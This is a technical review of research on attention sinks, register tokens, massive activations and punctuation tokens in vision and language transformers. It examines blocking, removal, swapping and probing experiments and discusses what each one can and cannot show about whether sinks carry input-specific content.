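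In the small and base models, the patches' contribution is almost perfectly aligned with the full output, so the registers' contribution must be small, nearly constant, or arranged in the same way as the patches'. This alignment breaks down as the models get larger, and in the giant model the registers' contribution is closer to the full output than the patches' is. Lappe and Giese found the same pattern on ImageNet.

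Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full outputs for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then gave it patch-only or register-only outputs for one new image per class and checked whether the correct class was among its top five predictions. With patch-only outputs, its accuracy was poor for the large and giant models. They concluded that these models don't extract class information from the patches in the last layer.

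The classification test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it gives the classifier input unlike its training data. If the registers add the same large vector for every image, removing that vector shifts all the outputs, and the classifier may fail even though the patches' part still contains everything it needs. Training a second classifier on patch-only outputs would show how much class information they contain. The CKA result avoids this problem, but the patches can still contribute information when CKA is low. In the invented example, only the patches distinguish image A from image B.

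### Why this is stronger evidence than a probe

Unlike a probe, Lappe and Giese's test measures what the model's own attention heads deliver to [CLS], after any filtering by the value matrices. Because CKA subtracts the average over images, a register contribution that was the same for every image could not lower the patches' score. The low score in the giant model is therefore evidence that the registers' contribution varies with the image and that this variation affects what [CLS] receives.

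For one image in the giant model, Lappe and Giese report a cosine similarity of −0.0092 between the patches' contribution and the full output, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. This is weaker evidence than the CKA result, because cosine similarity doesn't subtract averages, and a large constant vector from the registers could produce the same number. They also note that not every image shows such a large mismatch.

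The registers' contribution could still vary between images even if their value vectors were constant. Each register contributes its attention weight times its value, A_cls,ⱼ vⱼ, and the weight depends on the query of [CLS], which differs between images. A register with a fixed value vector v could add 0.2v for one image and 0.8v for another. With four registers and many heads, the weights could encode a good deal about the image. That information would come from [CLS], and the registers would only supply fixed vectors for it to combine. This is a serious possibility because Lappe and Giese found that attention varied widely in the giant model.

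Replacing every register's value vector with its average while keeping the original attention weights would separate the two explanations. If the patches' CKA stayed low, the attention weights would account for much of the variation. Sun and colleagues ran the closest existing test, replacing whole registers with their averages, but it can't separate the explanations because the model may have recovered any lost information from other tokens. Drexlin and colleagues' decoder shows that registers hold image-specific content, but not that [CLS] receives it.

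### What [CLS] keeps from earlier layers

Besides what it receives through attention, [CLS] keeps its previous state through the residual connection:

new state = Σ_patches Aⱼ vⱼ + A_cls,cls v_cls + previous state

Lappe and Giese left the previous state of [CLS] out of the register experiment and studied it separately in DINOv2 models without registers. They compared its length with the length of the patches' contribution in the last layer. Both matter in the three smaller models, but in the giant model the previous state is much longer. They also compared the direction of [CLS] after each layer with its final direction. The similarity jumps at the last layer in the smaller models but rises gradually in the giant model, where [CLS] is already close to its final direction one layer before the end.

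A large constant could explain both the length and the direction, so the CKA comparison is again more informative. In the larger models, the patches' contribution is poorly aligned with the full output. Lappe and Giese concluded that [CLS] itself works like a register, storing a summary that the last layer only adjusts.

The patches in this comparison include the many high-norm patches in the giant model without registers, yet the patches' contribution in the last layer does not reproduce the final summary. If [CLS] collects global information from high-norm patches, it must do most of this before the last layer.

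It also limits what we can conclude from the register experiment, where the registers supply most of the image-to-image variation in what the last attention step adds to [CLS]. If the giant model with registers also relies mainly on the previous state of [CLS], that addition may be only a small correction to the final summary. Lappe and Giese don't report its size.

Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without [CLS] in the hidden layers, so that attention maps again show which parts of the image the summary comes from. CaiT comes close to this design, but its patches could still store global information. Lappe and Giese acknowledge that this problem must be solved separately.

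All of these blocking tests use DINOv2, and models with other training objectives may gather information differently. The tests cover only the last layer, and even neighbouring layers can have different functions. In CaiT, Touvron and colleagues observed that the first class-attention layer focuses on the main object, while the second attends more to its surroundings. Blocking registers in earlier layers would show where [CLS] acquires the summary it carries into the last layer. That experiment would be harder to interpret, because every later layer would process a state that never occurred in training.

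## Replacement and removal tests on the first token of language models

Because of the causal mask, the first token in a language model's input attends only to itself, so a fixed start marker has the same keys and values for every prompt. Attending to it can act as a no-op, add a constant or keep attention away from other tokens, but it cannot supply information specific to the prompt.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed this on 500 questions about images, using two Qwen models that take images and text. (BOS stands for "beginning of sequence", the start marker.) They measured how far the first token's vector typically lies from its average over all inputs, relative to the length of that average. In both unmodified models, the vector was nearly the same for every input.

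### An ordinary word in first position

An ordinary word in first position can encode only which word it is. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so this is at most 15 bits. Some words are more likely than others to open a recipe, so a probe might guess the topic slightly better than chance, but no better than someone who had read only the first word.

Trained models seem to suppress most of the information about which word comes first. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2 13B has massive activations at two coordinates of the first token, whatever the word is. Over 100 texts, the activation larger in magnitude averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. The two averages give the vector a length of about 1,500. Layer normalisation then divides each coordinate by about 21, so a coordinate of median magnitude shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.02 before the model applies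 its learned scale. Different first words should therefore produce very similar keys and values.

In Llama-2 7B, massive activations also appear on the first full stop or newline, to which the mask argument does not apply.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

A constant can still be indispensable, as Xiao and colleagues found when they tried to run language models on very long texts. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Keeping only the most recent keys and values saves memory, but Llama-2 13B broke down when those of the first tokens in a 65,000-token book were dropped.

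The removal test measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of the book with newlines to test whether their content mattered. Perplexity was 5.60, only 0.2 higher than with the original tokens, so nearly all of the benefit of keeping four initial tokens does not depend on the original words. The remaining difference could come from the lost content or from the unusual opening.

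Further evidence comes from a slower method that also discards the beginning of the text, but recomputes the keys and values of the recent tokens for each new token. Perplexity stays low. Recomputation puts a different token in first position, where it can attend only to itself and can become the new sink. When keys and values are cached instead, the oldest remaining token still has those of an ordinary word in the middle of a text.

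The damage varies between models. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 400,000 tokens of text from books, keeping the total cache size the same within each row.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
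| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Only Llama-2 needs more than one of the first tokens. Falcon and Pythia get clearly worse without any of them but don't collapse, so catastrophic dependence on the sink isn't universal.

Dropping a token from the cache is a form of blocking, so the attention it would have received goes to the remaining tokens. If the first token had 70% of a head's attention, the weights on the remaining tokens grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to this change in the softmax denominator. Their experiment supports the explanation but can't show whether losing the token's value vector also matters.

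### Models trained with a dedicated sink

Xiao and colleagues also trained three small models with 160 million parameters each. The first was ordinary, the second had an extra position with a key and value of zero in every attention head, and the third had a learned token at the start of every training text.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
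| Extra zero key and value | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned start token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned start token is the clearest case of a token that is the same for every text but that the model still needs. The causal mask prevents it from holding any information about the text, yet perplexity is 18.01 with it and 1,235 without it.

The second model's collapse when its first tokens are removed is harder to explain, because it already has a position with no content to absorb surplus attention. That position's key of zero is a likelier cause than the lack of a constant that a real token would supply. A key of zero gives the same score for every query, so a head can use the position only by lowering all its other scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that with a learned key and a value of zero, sinks on the first token disappeared and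 the loss did not rise.

OpenAI used a similar design in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account from the group behind the cache experiments, each head has one learned number that enters its softmax. With sᵢⱼ for the score between tokens *i* and *j*, and b for the learned number, the weights become

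Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ))

The extra term in gpt-oss takes up attention but has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. Unlike a learned start token, it has the same score for every query. Its use in a model with about 120 billion parameters suggests that large models can be trained with an empty sink, though gpt-oss may still use constants from its first token as well.

### Massive activations as a bias term

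Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in the Llama-2 models either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts, at the layer where the activations first appear. The 7B model has four of them when the text contains a full stop or newline, and the 13B model has two. Accuracy in the table is the average over five sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, on which guessing would score about 40%.

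| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2 7B | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2 7B | Set to averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2 13B | Set to averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing these four activations left the 7B model doing no better than guessing, while zeroing four median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing the original four with their averages worked as well as leaving them unchanged, so the model depends on these activations but not on their variation between texts.

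Sun and colleagues conclude that these numbers act as a bias term. To show where this constant enters, they split the attention output of token *i* into the part from the sinks, S, and the part from all other tokens:

oᵢ = Σ_{s∈S} Aᵢₛ vₛ + Σ_{j∉S} Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the attention sinks in Llama-2 7B are "Summer" and the first full stop. Their summed contribution to the attention output is nearly identical for all tokens in the prompt and very similar for other prompts, so they act as a nearly constant bias.

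We could have predicted most of this result for "Summer" from the causal mask. The result for the full stop is a real finding, but the evidence is limited because the replacement fixed only two of the 4,096 coordinates of its vector, and plots can look similar even when there are small differences between inputs.

The zeroing test has another limitation. The massive activations shape the sinks' keys as well as their values, and attention concentrates on these tokens only after the activations appear. Zeroing the activations probably stops the tokens from being sinks, so the damage may come from a missing constant, misdirected attention, or both.

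Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary small GPT-2 model, one with a learned start token, and one with a learned key k′ and value v′ in every head, an addition Jiang and colleagues later made when they edited OpenCLIP. All three models performed equally well, but only the one with k′ and v′ had no massive activations. The difference makes sense because a start token has to pass through the same matrices as every other token, so the model has to build an unusual vector to get an unusual key and value. It can learn k′ and v′ directly.

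This supports the view that ordinary models use massive activations to construct something like k′ and v′. But the model with a learned key and a zero value performed equally well, which suggests that a model can be trained without v′. A pretrained model may still depend on a constant like v′, even if another model could have learned to work without it.

### A short value vector that opposes the others

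Testing whether the constant itself matters requires changing the sink's value vector while leaving its key alone. Cunningham and Cirone (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Contribution Weights* to test the claim that a sink with a short value vector has no effect. That claim does not account for the vector's direction or the attention that still goes to other tokens.

Their measure takes direction into account. The contribution of token *j* to the output of token *i* is

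cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, Aᵢⱼvⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = Aᵢⱼ · (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the value vector after the output matrix and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. It is the share of the output that comes from token *j*, measured along the output's own direction. The shares add up to 1, and a token that pulls against the output has a negative share. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, ‖Aᵢⱼvⱼ‖, includes the first two factors but not the cosine.

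To check the measure, Cunningham and Cirone zeroed the value vectors of the tokens it ranked highest and recorded the rise in perplexity. When they excluded sinks, perplexity rose more with this ranking than with rankings by attention or weighted length, so the cosine seems to help identify the tokens that matter.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token receives 70.8% of the attention on average but contributes only 14.2% of a layer's output. The paper lists the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one set may be a copying error.

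But the first token's value vector also points away from the others. Its cosine with the value vectors of later tokens is about −0.2, while theirs with each other is about +0.2. These numbers seem small, but their effect accumulates over many tokens. Suppose that later tokens have value vectors of length 1 and that a head spreads its remaining attention evenly over a large number *n* of them. The squared length of their average is

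(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) / n ≈ 0.2

so the average has a length of about 0.45. Now suppose the sink's value vector has a length of only 0.2. Its component along the direction of the average is −0.2 · 0.2 / 0.45, or about −0.09. If the sink gets 70% of the attention, the other tokens add 0.3 · 0.45 ≈ 0.13 in their shared direction and the sink subtracts 0.7 · 0.09 ≈ 0.06. A vector a fifth as long as the others thus cancels nearly half of what they add together.

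Cunningham and Cirone think the opposition exists because many small attention weights would otherwise push every output in the direction that the other tokens share, even when none of those tokens is relevant.

One test multiplied the sink's vector by a factor between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30, where the model has attention sinks. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. The key stayed the same, so within each layer the sink still drew attention away from other tokens. This is good evidence that the vector affects the trained model's predictions despite its small norm.

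The evidence that the first token's constant vector works by opposing the vectors of other tokens is weaker. Later layers were trained with this vector present, so removing it could harm performance whatever its direction. Replacing it with a vector of the same length at right angles to the other tokens' vectors would test whether the opposition matters.

Two other observations that Cunningham and Cirone cite don't settle this either. First, when they zeroed the sink's vector, small head outputs began to point in the direction that other tokens share. We should expect this from any sink, because the output is then just a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

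Second, a head's output is shortest when the sink gets somewhat less than all the attention. Let *a* be the sink's weight, *s* the length of its value vector, κ the length of the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, and γ the inner product of the two. Then

‖o‖² = a²s² + 2a(1 − a)γ + (1 − a)²κ²

They attribute the minimum below *a* = 1 to the sink's opposition, which makes γ negative. Opposition makes the minimum deeper but isn't necessary for it, because when the sink is at right angles to the others, γ is zero and the minimum is at *a* = κ²/(κ² + s²), which is also below 1.

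The first token still has no input-specific content. In Llama 3.1 8B it is a start marker, so its value vector is the same for every input. This vector can usefully oppose the value vectors of other tokens because those share a direction that also varies little between texts.

### The "global signal" in models for video and audio

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied language models that also process video and sound. They concluded that the sink's value vector acts as "a global signal that organises the representation as a whole". This wording suggests that the sink is more than a constant, and one might take it to mean that the sink holds a summary of the video.

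The result of a removal test depends on which tokens count as sinks. Yoo and colleagues compared two ways of finding them in Qwen2.5-Omni. A rule from work on images and text marked roughly a quarter to a third of all tokens as sinks in the 7B model, including some that showed the object in the question. Sun and colleagues' rule for massive activations marked only the token at index 2. Disabling that token's sink coordinates reduced accuracy on a test of audio-visual questions from 71.60% to zero, while disabling the same coordinates in all the other tokens marked by the first rule left accuracy at 71.06%.

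A token at index 2 can attend to at most two earlier tokens. Yoo and colleagues describe this token as structural, and the tokens before it presumably also belong to the fixed template that opens every prompt. Its vector would then be the same for every video. "Global" can only mean that all later tokens receive the same signal, not that the signal describes the whole input. This is consistent with their own analysis, in which they use Sun and colleagues' decomposition and call the sink's value vector a shared bias.

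Their interventions give no evidence that the sink contributes more than a constant. They removed single heads and found that a head's attention to the sink didn't predict how its removal changed accuracy. Removing one head with 76% of its attention on the sink raised accuracy on the two parts of the test by 0.88 and 0.48 points. Removing another with 78% lowered it by 3.43 and 0.48 points. Heads with strong sinks are therefore not always redundant, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found. But removing a head also removes what it takes from other tokens, so these tests don't isolate the sink's contribution.

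Yoo and colleagues also set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero. This removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy from 65.79% to 61.31% on one set of video questions and from 54.14% to 48.62% on another. They concluded that the key carries meaningful information. But a constant key would give the same result, because changing the key redirects attention whether or not it contains any information about the video.

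They then let the sink attend to the whole input, from the layer where it first becomes a sink to the second-to-last layer. Its outputs hardly changed until the last layer. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons, but only by 0.09 to 0.25 points, while the standard deviation of accuracy across repeated runs of unmodified models with random sampling was 0.3 to 1.1 points. So the models gain little from letting the sink see the video, at least after the sink has formed.

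Pushing the outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value vector worked slightly better, with gains of 0.31 to 0.70 points on the three parts of one test. If these gains are real, they come from adding more of the same constant. In repeated runs of this method, average accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons and fell slightly in the other two.

### Giving the first token access to the prompt

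Zhu and colleagues start from the causal-mask argument and lift the restriction on the first token. While the model reads the prompt, they let this token attend to all of it in a single layer. Every other token keeps its normal mask, the weights stay the same, and the model then generates its answer as usual.

The first token contains information that identifies the prompt. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average over all inputs from the first token's vector, then looked for the most similar of 500 prompts, each represented by the average of its other tokens' vectors. Random guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time. At the best layer, the match was correct for about 68% of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

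This contrasts with the nearly unchanged sink in Qwen2.5-Omni. The measure may partly explain the contrast, because subtracting the average reveals differences that a large constant would hide. The layer may also matter. Once a token has massive activations, an attention update is small compared with its existing vector, but in an earlier layer the same update could change the token completely and perhaps prevent the massive activations from forming.

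The edit also improved answers. The table compares average accuracy over four benchmarks with the best alternative method that Zhu and colleagues tested.

| Model and type of input | Best alternative | First token sees the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images and text | 73.98% | 74.27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images and text | 77.26% | 78.62% |
| Gemma-3-4B, images and text | 66.96% | 68.25% |
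| Gemma-3-12B, images and text | 72.69% | 73.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text only | 57.26% | 60.86% |
| Gemma-3-12B, text only | 69.34% | 70.78% |

Most of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The gain for Llama looks larger partly because both versions used step-by-step reasoning, which hurts the unedited model on two of the four benchmarks. If the unedited model used the better of direct answers and step-by-step reasoning on each benchmark, it would average 59.7%, about one point below the edited model. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models with and without the edit. The edited versions scored 0.7 to 3.1 points higher on two text benchmarks, but these results come from only one training run per version.

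Even if the gains are reliable, they don't show that the models use the summary. The edit also makes the first token a weaker sink, so more attention goes to the prompt itself. In Qwen3-VL, the first token's share of attention fell by 52 percentage points. In Llama it fell by only 2 points, yet accuracy still improved, which suggests that the new content may help on its own. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate the two effects. Giving the first token the summary of an unrelated prompt could separate them. If the model still improved, the benefit would come from the redistributed attention rather than the summary.

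## Probing and deletion tests on punctuation and other filler tokens

A full stop in a language model can hold content that a start marker cannot, because the causal mask lets it attend to the sentence it closes. Storing content there also helps prediction, because the model predicts the next word from the full stop's own vector. Almost anything can follow a full stop, so a good prediction depends on what came before.

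A punctuation token may store information about the text without being an attention sink. A page of text has dozens of full stops and commas, but in Llama-2 7B the massive activations that accompany sinks appear only on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. If a comma stores a good deal about the text but receives ordinary attention, it is evidence about how models store context, but not about sinks.

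### Rebuilding the preceding text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text a single token contains. They ran a text through a language model, took one token's vectors from all layers and combined them into a single vector with a small trained network. A second, trainable copy of the language model received only this vector and had to reproduce everything before the token. The score for token *i* is

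Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector and the w's are the preceding tokens. A lower score means that the copy can rebuild the text more accurately, so the token contains more of its context.

On random fragments of Wikipedia, determiners (such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the models tested, including several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama. Prepositions also scored low. Nouns were among the worst tokens for rebuilding the text, and adjectives also did poorly. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use seemingly unimportant tokens to collect memory or overall meaning.

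This probe is more demanding than most because it has to recover the text itself, not just one property of it. The trained copy can predict part of any text from the regularities of English alone, but it can do so for every type of token, so comparing the types is still informative.

However, a simpler explanation for the low scores is that the vector of "the" may contain so much context only because it is used to predict the next word, without any other token attending to it. Predicting the noun after "the" requires information about the topic of the text, while the token after a noun is often a preposition or a comma, which is easier to predict from grammar. The score can't rule out this explanation because it combines all layers, including the last, whose output no other token can attend to.

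The score also doesn't involve attention weights, so it can't show whether these tokens are sinks. Full stops and commas do attract heavy attention in BERT, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the most attended ones only slightly tended to have short value vectors. Some punctuation could therefore be both heavily attended and informative, but a low score doesn't identify it.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also fitted a linear map from each layer to the next and measured how far each token departed from it. Tokens with more context tended to follow the map more closely, as one might expect if the layers mostly carry stored content forward. But the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B to 0.05 in Llama 3 8B.

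### Deleting filler words from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted filler tokens from the input to test whether they matter for performance. They tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on BABILong, a benchmark of questions about a few simple facts hidden in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. In one condition, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords (common function words) and punctuation marks that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

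| Text given to the model | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Without articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Without punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Without stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Without stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o's selective deletions | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Every deletion lowered accuracy in every model, except that Llama 3 8B scored 0.1 points higher on BABILong with articles deleted. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that language models often store important context in filler tokens.

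The losses don't follow the context scores very well. Determiners were among the tokens with the most context, yet deleting articles lowers the score on each benchmark by only about one point. Deleting stopwords lowers scores far more, but stopword lists usually include words such as "not" and "before", and removing these can change the answer to a question. Deleting punctuation lowers the BABILong score by 3.9 points, but a reader of that benchmark needs to see where a hidden fact begins and ends, and a person would probably find the text harder to follow without punctuation too.

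GPT-4o's deletions should have avoided this problem, and they still lowered accuracy. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse on BABILong with these selective deletions than with all stopwords and punctuation removed (31.2% against 31.4% for Mistral, 30.8% against 32.2% for Qwen). If the drop in accuracy came from missing storage tokens, removing fewer of them should have done less damage. GPT-4o may have changed the long texts in other ways, or the differences may be noise.

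Deleting a token also can't show where a model stores information. The model processes the shortened text from the beginning, so any remaining token can store what the deleted one would have stored. The model also has fewer tokens to compute with. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) suggesting that punctuation can provide extra computation whatever its linguistic function. If so, deleting punctuation could lower accuracy even when it stores nothing about the text.

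### Zeroing punctuation inside three models

Chauhan and colleagues avoided these problems by changing the model's internal states instead of the text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and small DeepSeek and Gemma models on RuleTaker, a collection of logic puzzles. Each prompt gives facts and rules and ends with a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers are true, false and unknown. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 and Gemma answered 96% of new puzzles correctly, and DeepSeek answered 93% correctly.

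Chauhan and colleagues set the vectors of some tokens to zero at the output of a chosen layer and ran the later layers as usual. They called full stops and question marks necessary at that layer if zeroing them ruined accuracy, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high when every other token was zeroed. A zeroed token stays in the sequence, so it can still receive attention and gain new content in later layers. The table numbers layers from 0.

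| Model | Parameters | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both sufficient and necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 billion | first and last | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result may be weaker evidence than it seems that punctuation carries all the information about the puzzle through the second half of the model. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The question mark is also the last token of the prompt, and classifiers built on GPT-2 usually read their answer from the last token. If this one does, any last token would be necessary in the final layers, and a prompt that ended in a word might give the same result.

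The full stops are more informative because they come earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 they are necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and they become sufficient at layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the question mark collects information from the full stops around this layer.

At layer 4, accuracy was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the full stops were zeroed. Keeping more of the prompt therefore lowered accuracy, an effect Chauhan and colleagues call dilution. They confirmed it by zeroing the full stops, keeping the question mark and restoring a growing share of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy fell gradually as more tokens were restored.

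Dilution suggests that the full stops do something other than supply content. If the question mark alone is enough at layer 4, its vector already contains what the model needs for the answer, so the damage from zeroing the full stops can't come from missing facts. The words must be interfering in some way. Intact full stops may draw attention away from the words, as a sink would, and stop doing so when zeroed. Chauhan and colleagues didn't measure attention to these tokens, so this is a guess. Comparing attention maps from layer 5 onwards, with and without the full stops, would test it.

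DeepSeek's first-layer result is also questionable. After one attention step, a full stop can hold little more than a weighted mixture of the words before it, which seems too little to answer questions that combine several facts and rules. The study didn't test zeroing the same number of other tokens, so we don't know how much the effect is specific to punctuation in any of the three models.

### Swapping the first full stop between two texts

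A second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues is better evidence of what a full stop contains, because it replaces the full stop's vector with another ordinary vector instead of zeros. One prompt began "Dave is nice." and the other began "Ben is purple." They copied the vector of the first full stop from the second prompt into the first, then asked, "Is Ben purple?" The first prompt never mentions Ben, so a model that gives the answer for the second prompt must have got it from the full stop.

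In DeepSeek, just over 20% of answers matched the second prompt when the swap took place in the first few layers. The share jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then returned to 20%. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, although less abruptly. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had a negligible effect at every layer.

Swapping the words of the first sentence without its full stop worked well in early layers and then lost most of its effect. In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this loss coincided with layer 4, where swapping the full stop had its greatest effect. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the first four layers transfer the sentence's content to its full stop. In DeepSeek, the effect of swapping the full stop later fell, which suggests that other tokens had already received its information, so changing it no longer mattered.

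If a full stop contributed the same thing to every text, swapping it would have no effect. This experiment therefore shows that full stops carry input-specific content that two of the models use, which neither the reconstruction scores nor the deletions could establish. Tigges and colleagues similarly found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that signals about sentiment collect at punctuation, as Chauhan and colleagues note in reviewing earlier research.

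Gemma solves the puzzles as accurately as GPT-2 but doesn't seem to need a summary at the first full stop, so such summaries are only one way to solve this task. This makes it risky to generalise from one model to language models as a whole.

We don't know why the models differ. Chauhan and colleagues suggest context length, and write that GPT-2 has the shortest, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma. But their own comparison lists about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma, which doesn't match that order. They also mention that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model. Fine-tuning could also explain the difference, since they retrained all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices, for the other two. GPT-2 may have learned to rely on full stops during fine-tuning, on a dataset of short sentences that each state one fact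 or rule.

### Sinks that mark the tokens attending to them

None of these experiments started from a token known to be a sink. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, did, and asked why sinks appear in the middle of a text when the first token is already available. They noticed that in some heads of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, two sinks divide the text between them. They describe what follows as "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish:

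1. Catch: a group of tokens gives nearly all its attention in one head to the same sink.
2. Tag: because Aᵢₛ is close to 1, the head's output for each of these tokens is roughly the sink's value vector, oᵢ ≈ vₛ. All of them receive the same mark.
3. Release: the mark enters each token's residual stream, where later layers can use it to tell the groups apart.

They showed the catch in the attention weights of one head in layer 3. To show the tag, they reduced the head's outputs to their two or three main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. Tokens that attended to the same sink had the same colour. Fourteen layers later, the tokens' vectors still fell into similar groups. This shows that the tags persist, but not that later layers use them.

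A sink that tags tokens needs a value vector long enough to affect the head's output, so it isn't a no-op in that head. The vector needn't contain anything about the text, though. Suppose the first sink always supplies the vector v₁ and the second always supplies v₂. A token that receives v₂ then carries the information that it belongs to the second group, because the information lies in which tokens receive each vector.

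Zhang and colleagues built a small model that works this way. Its input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in it, and it must output the average of the numbers after the separator. Each number x enters as the pair (x, −1), where the second coordinate is a tag. The separator enters as (0, −s), with s large. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the inner product of their pairs, and the value vector is the tag with its sign reversed. With s = 10, the numbers 0.4 and 0.8 before the separator, and 0.3 and 0.5 after it, the tags change roughly as follows.

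| Token | Tag at the start | Added by the first layer | Tag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10 | 9 |

The numbers before the separator can't attend to it, so they attend to ordinary numbers and receive 1. Those after it attend almost entirely to the separator and receive 10. In the second layer, the last token's score for each token is the product of their tags. The two tagged numbers get a score of about 81 and everything else gets about 0, so softmax divides the attention almost equally between 0.3 and 0.5. This layer's value matrix uses only the first coordinate, so the output is 0.4, the correct average.

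The sink here adds a large vector, and the model fails without it. In Ran-Milo's task, which also involves averaging, the sink served as an off switch and had to add almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that a model with these particular weights computes the average as s grows. They claim to have proved that averaging requires this mechanism, but the theorem doesn't rule out other solutions. The abstract of the revised version, *Attention Sinks* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025), is more careful and describes a problem that the mechanism can solve and in which it emerges through training.

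Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence that a large model needs the mechanism by compressing Phi-3 Medium by 50% with OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT. Only OATS preserves the low-rank part of each weight matrix, which a small number of directions can describe. In the head they plotted, a late sink disappeared after compression with Wanda or SparseGPT. The three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model's lead grew, while the SparseGPT model gained nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues argue that tags help a model keep the examples apart. This is plausible, but compression alters every layer, and OATS may preserve other things that help a model learn from examples.

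### The truth of a statement in a sink's mark

In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues report that the tags separate groups and also carry meaningful information that probes can read, such as whether a statement is true. They name punctuation as a common example of a sink that depends on the prompt, unlike the first token. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, they found the mechanism in more heads, and it accounted for more of the variation in token vectors. Sinks were just as common in recent models that normalise their queries and keys.

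The full stop is the same token after "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", so if its value vector encodes whether the statement is true, that information must have come from the sentence. This is the most direct evidence in language models that a sink supplies input-specific content. However, a head that gives 95% of its attention to a sink still takes 5% from other tokens, and a probe on the head's output could be detecting information from those tokens instead. Probing the sink's value vector alone would rule this out.

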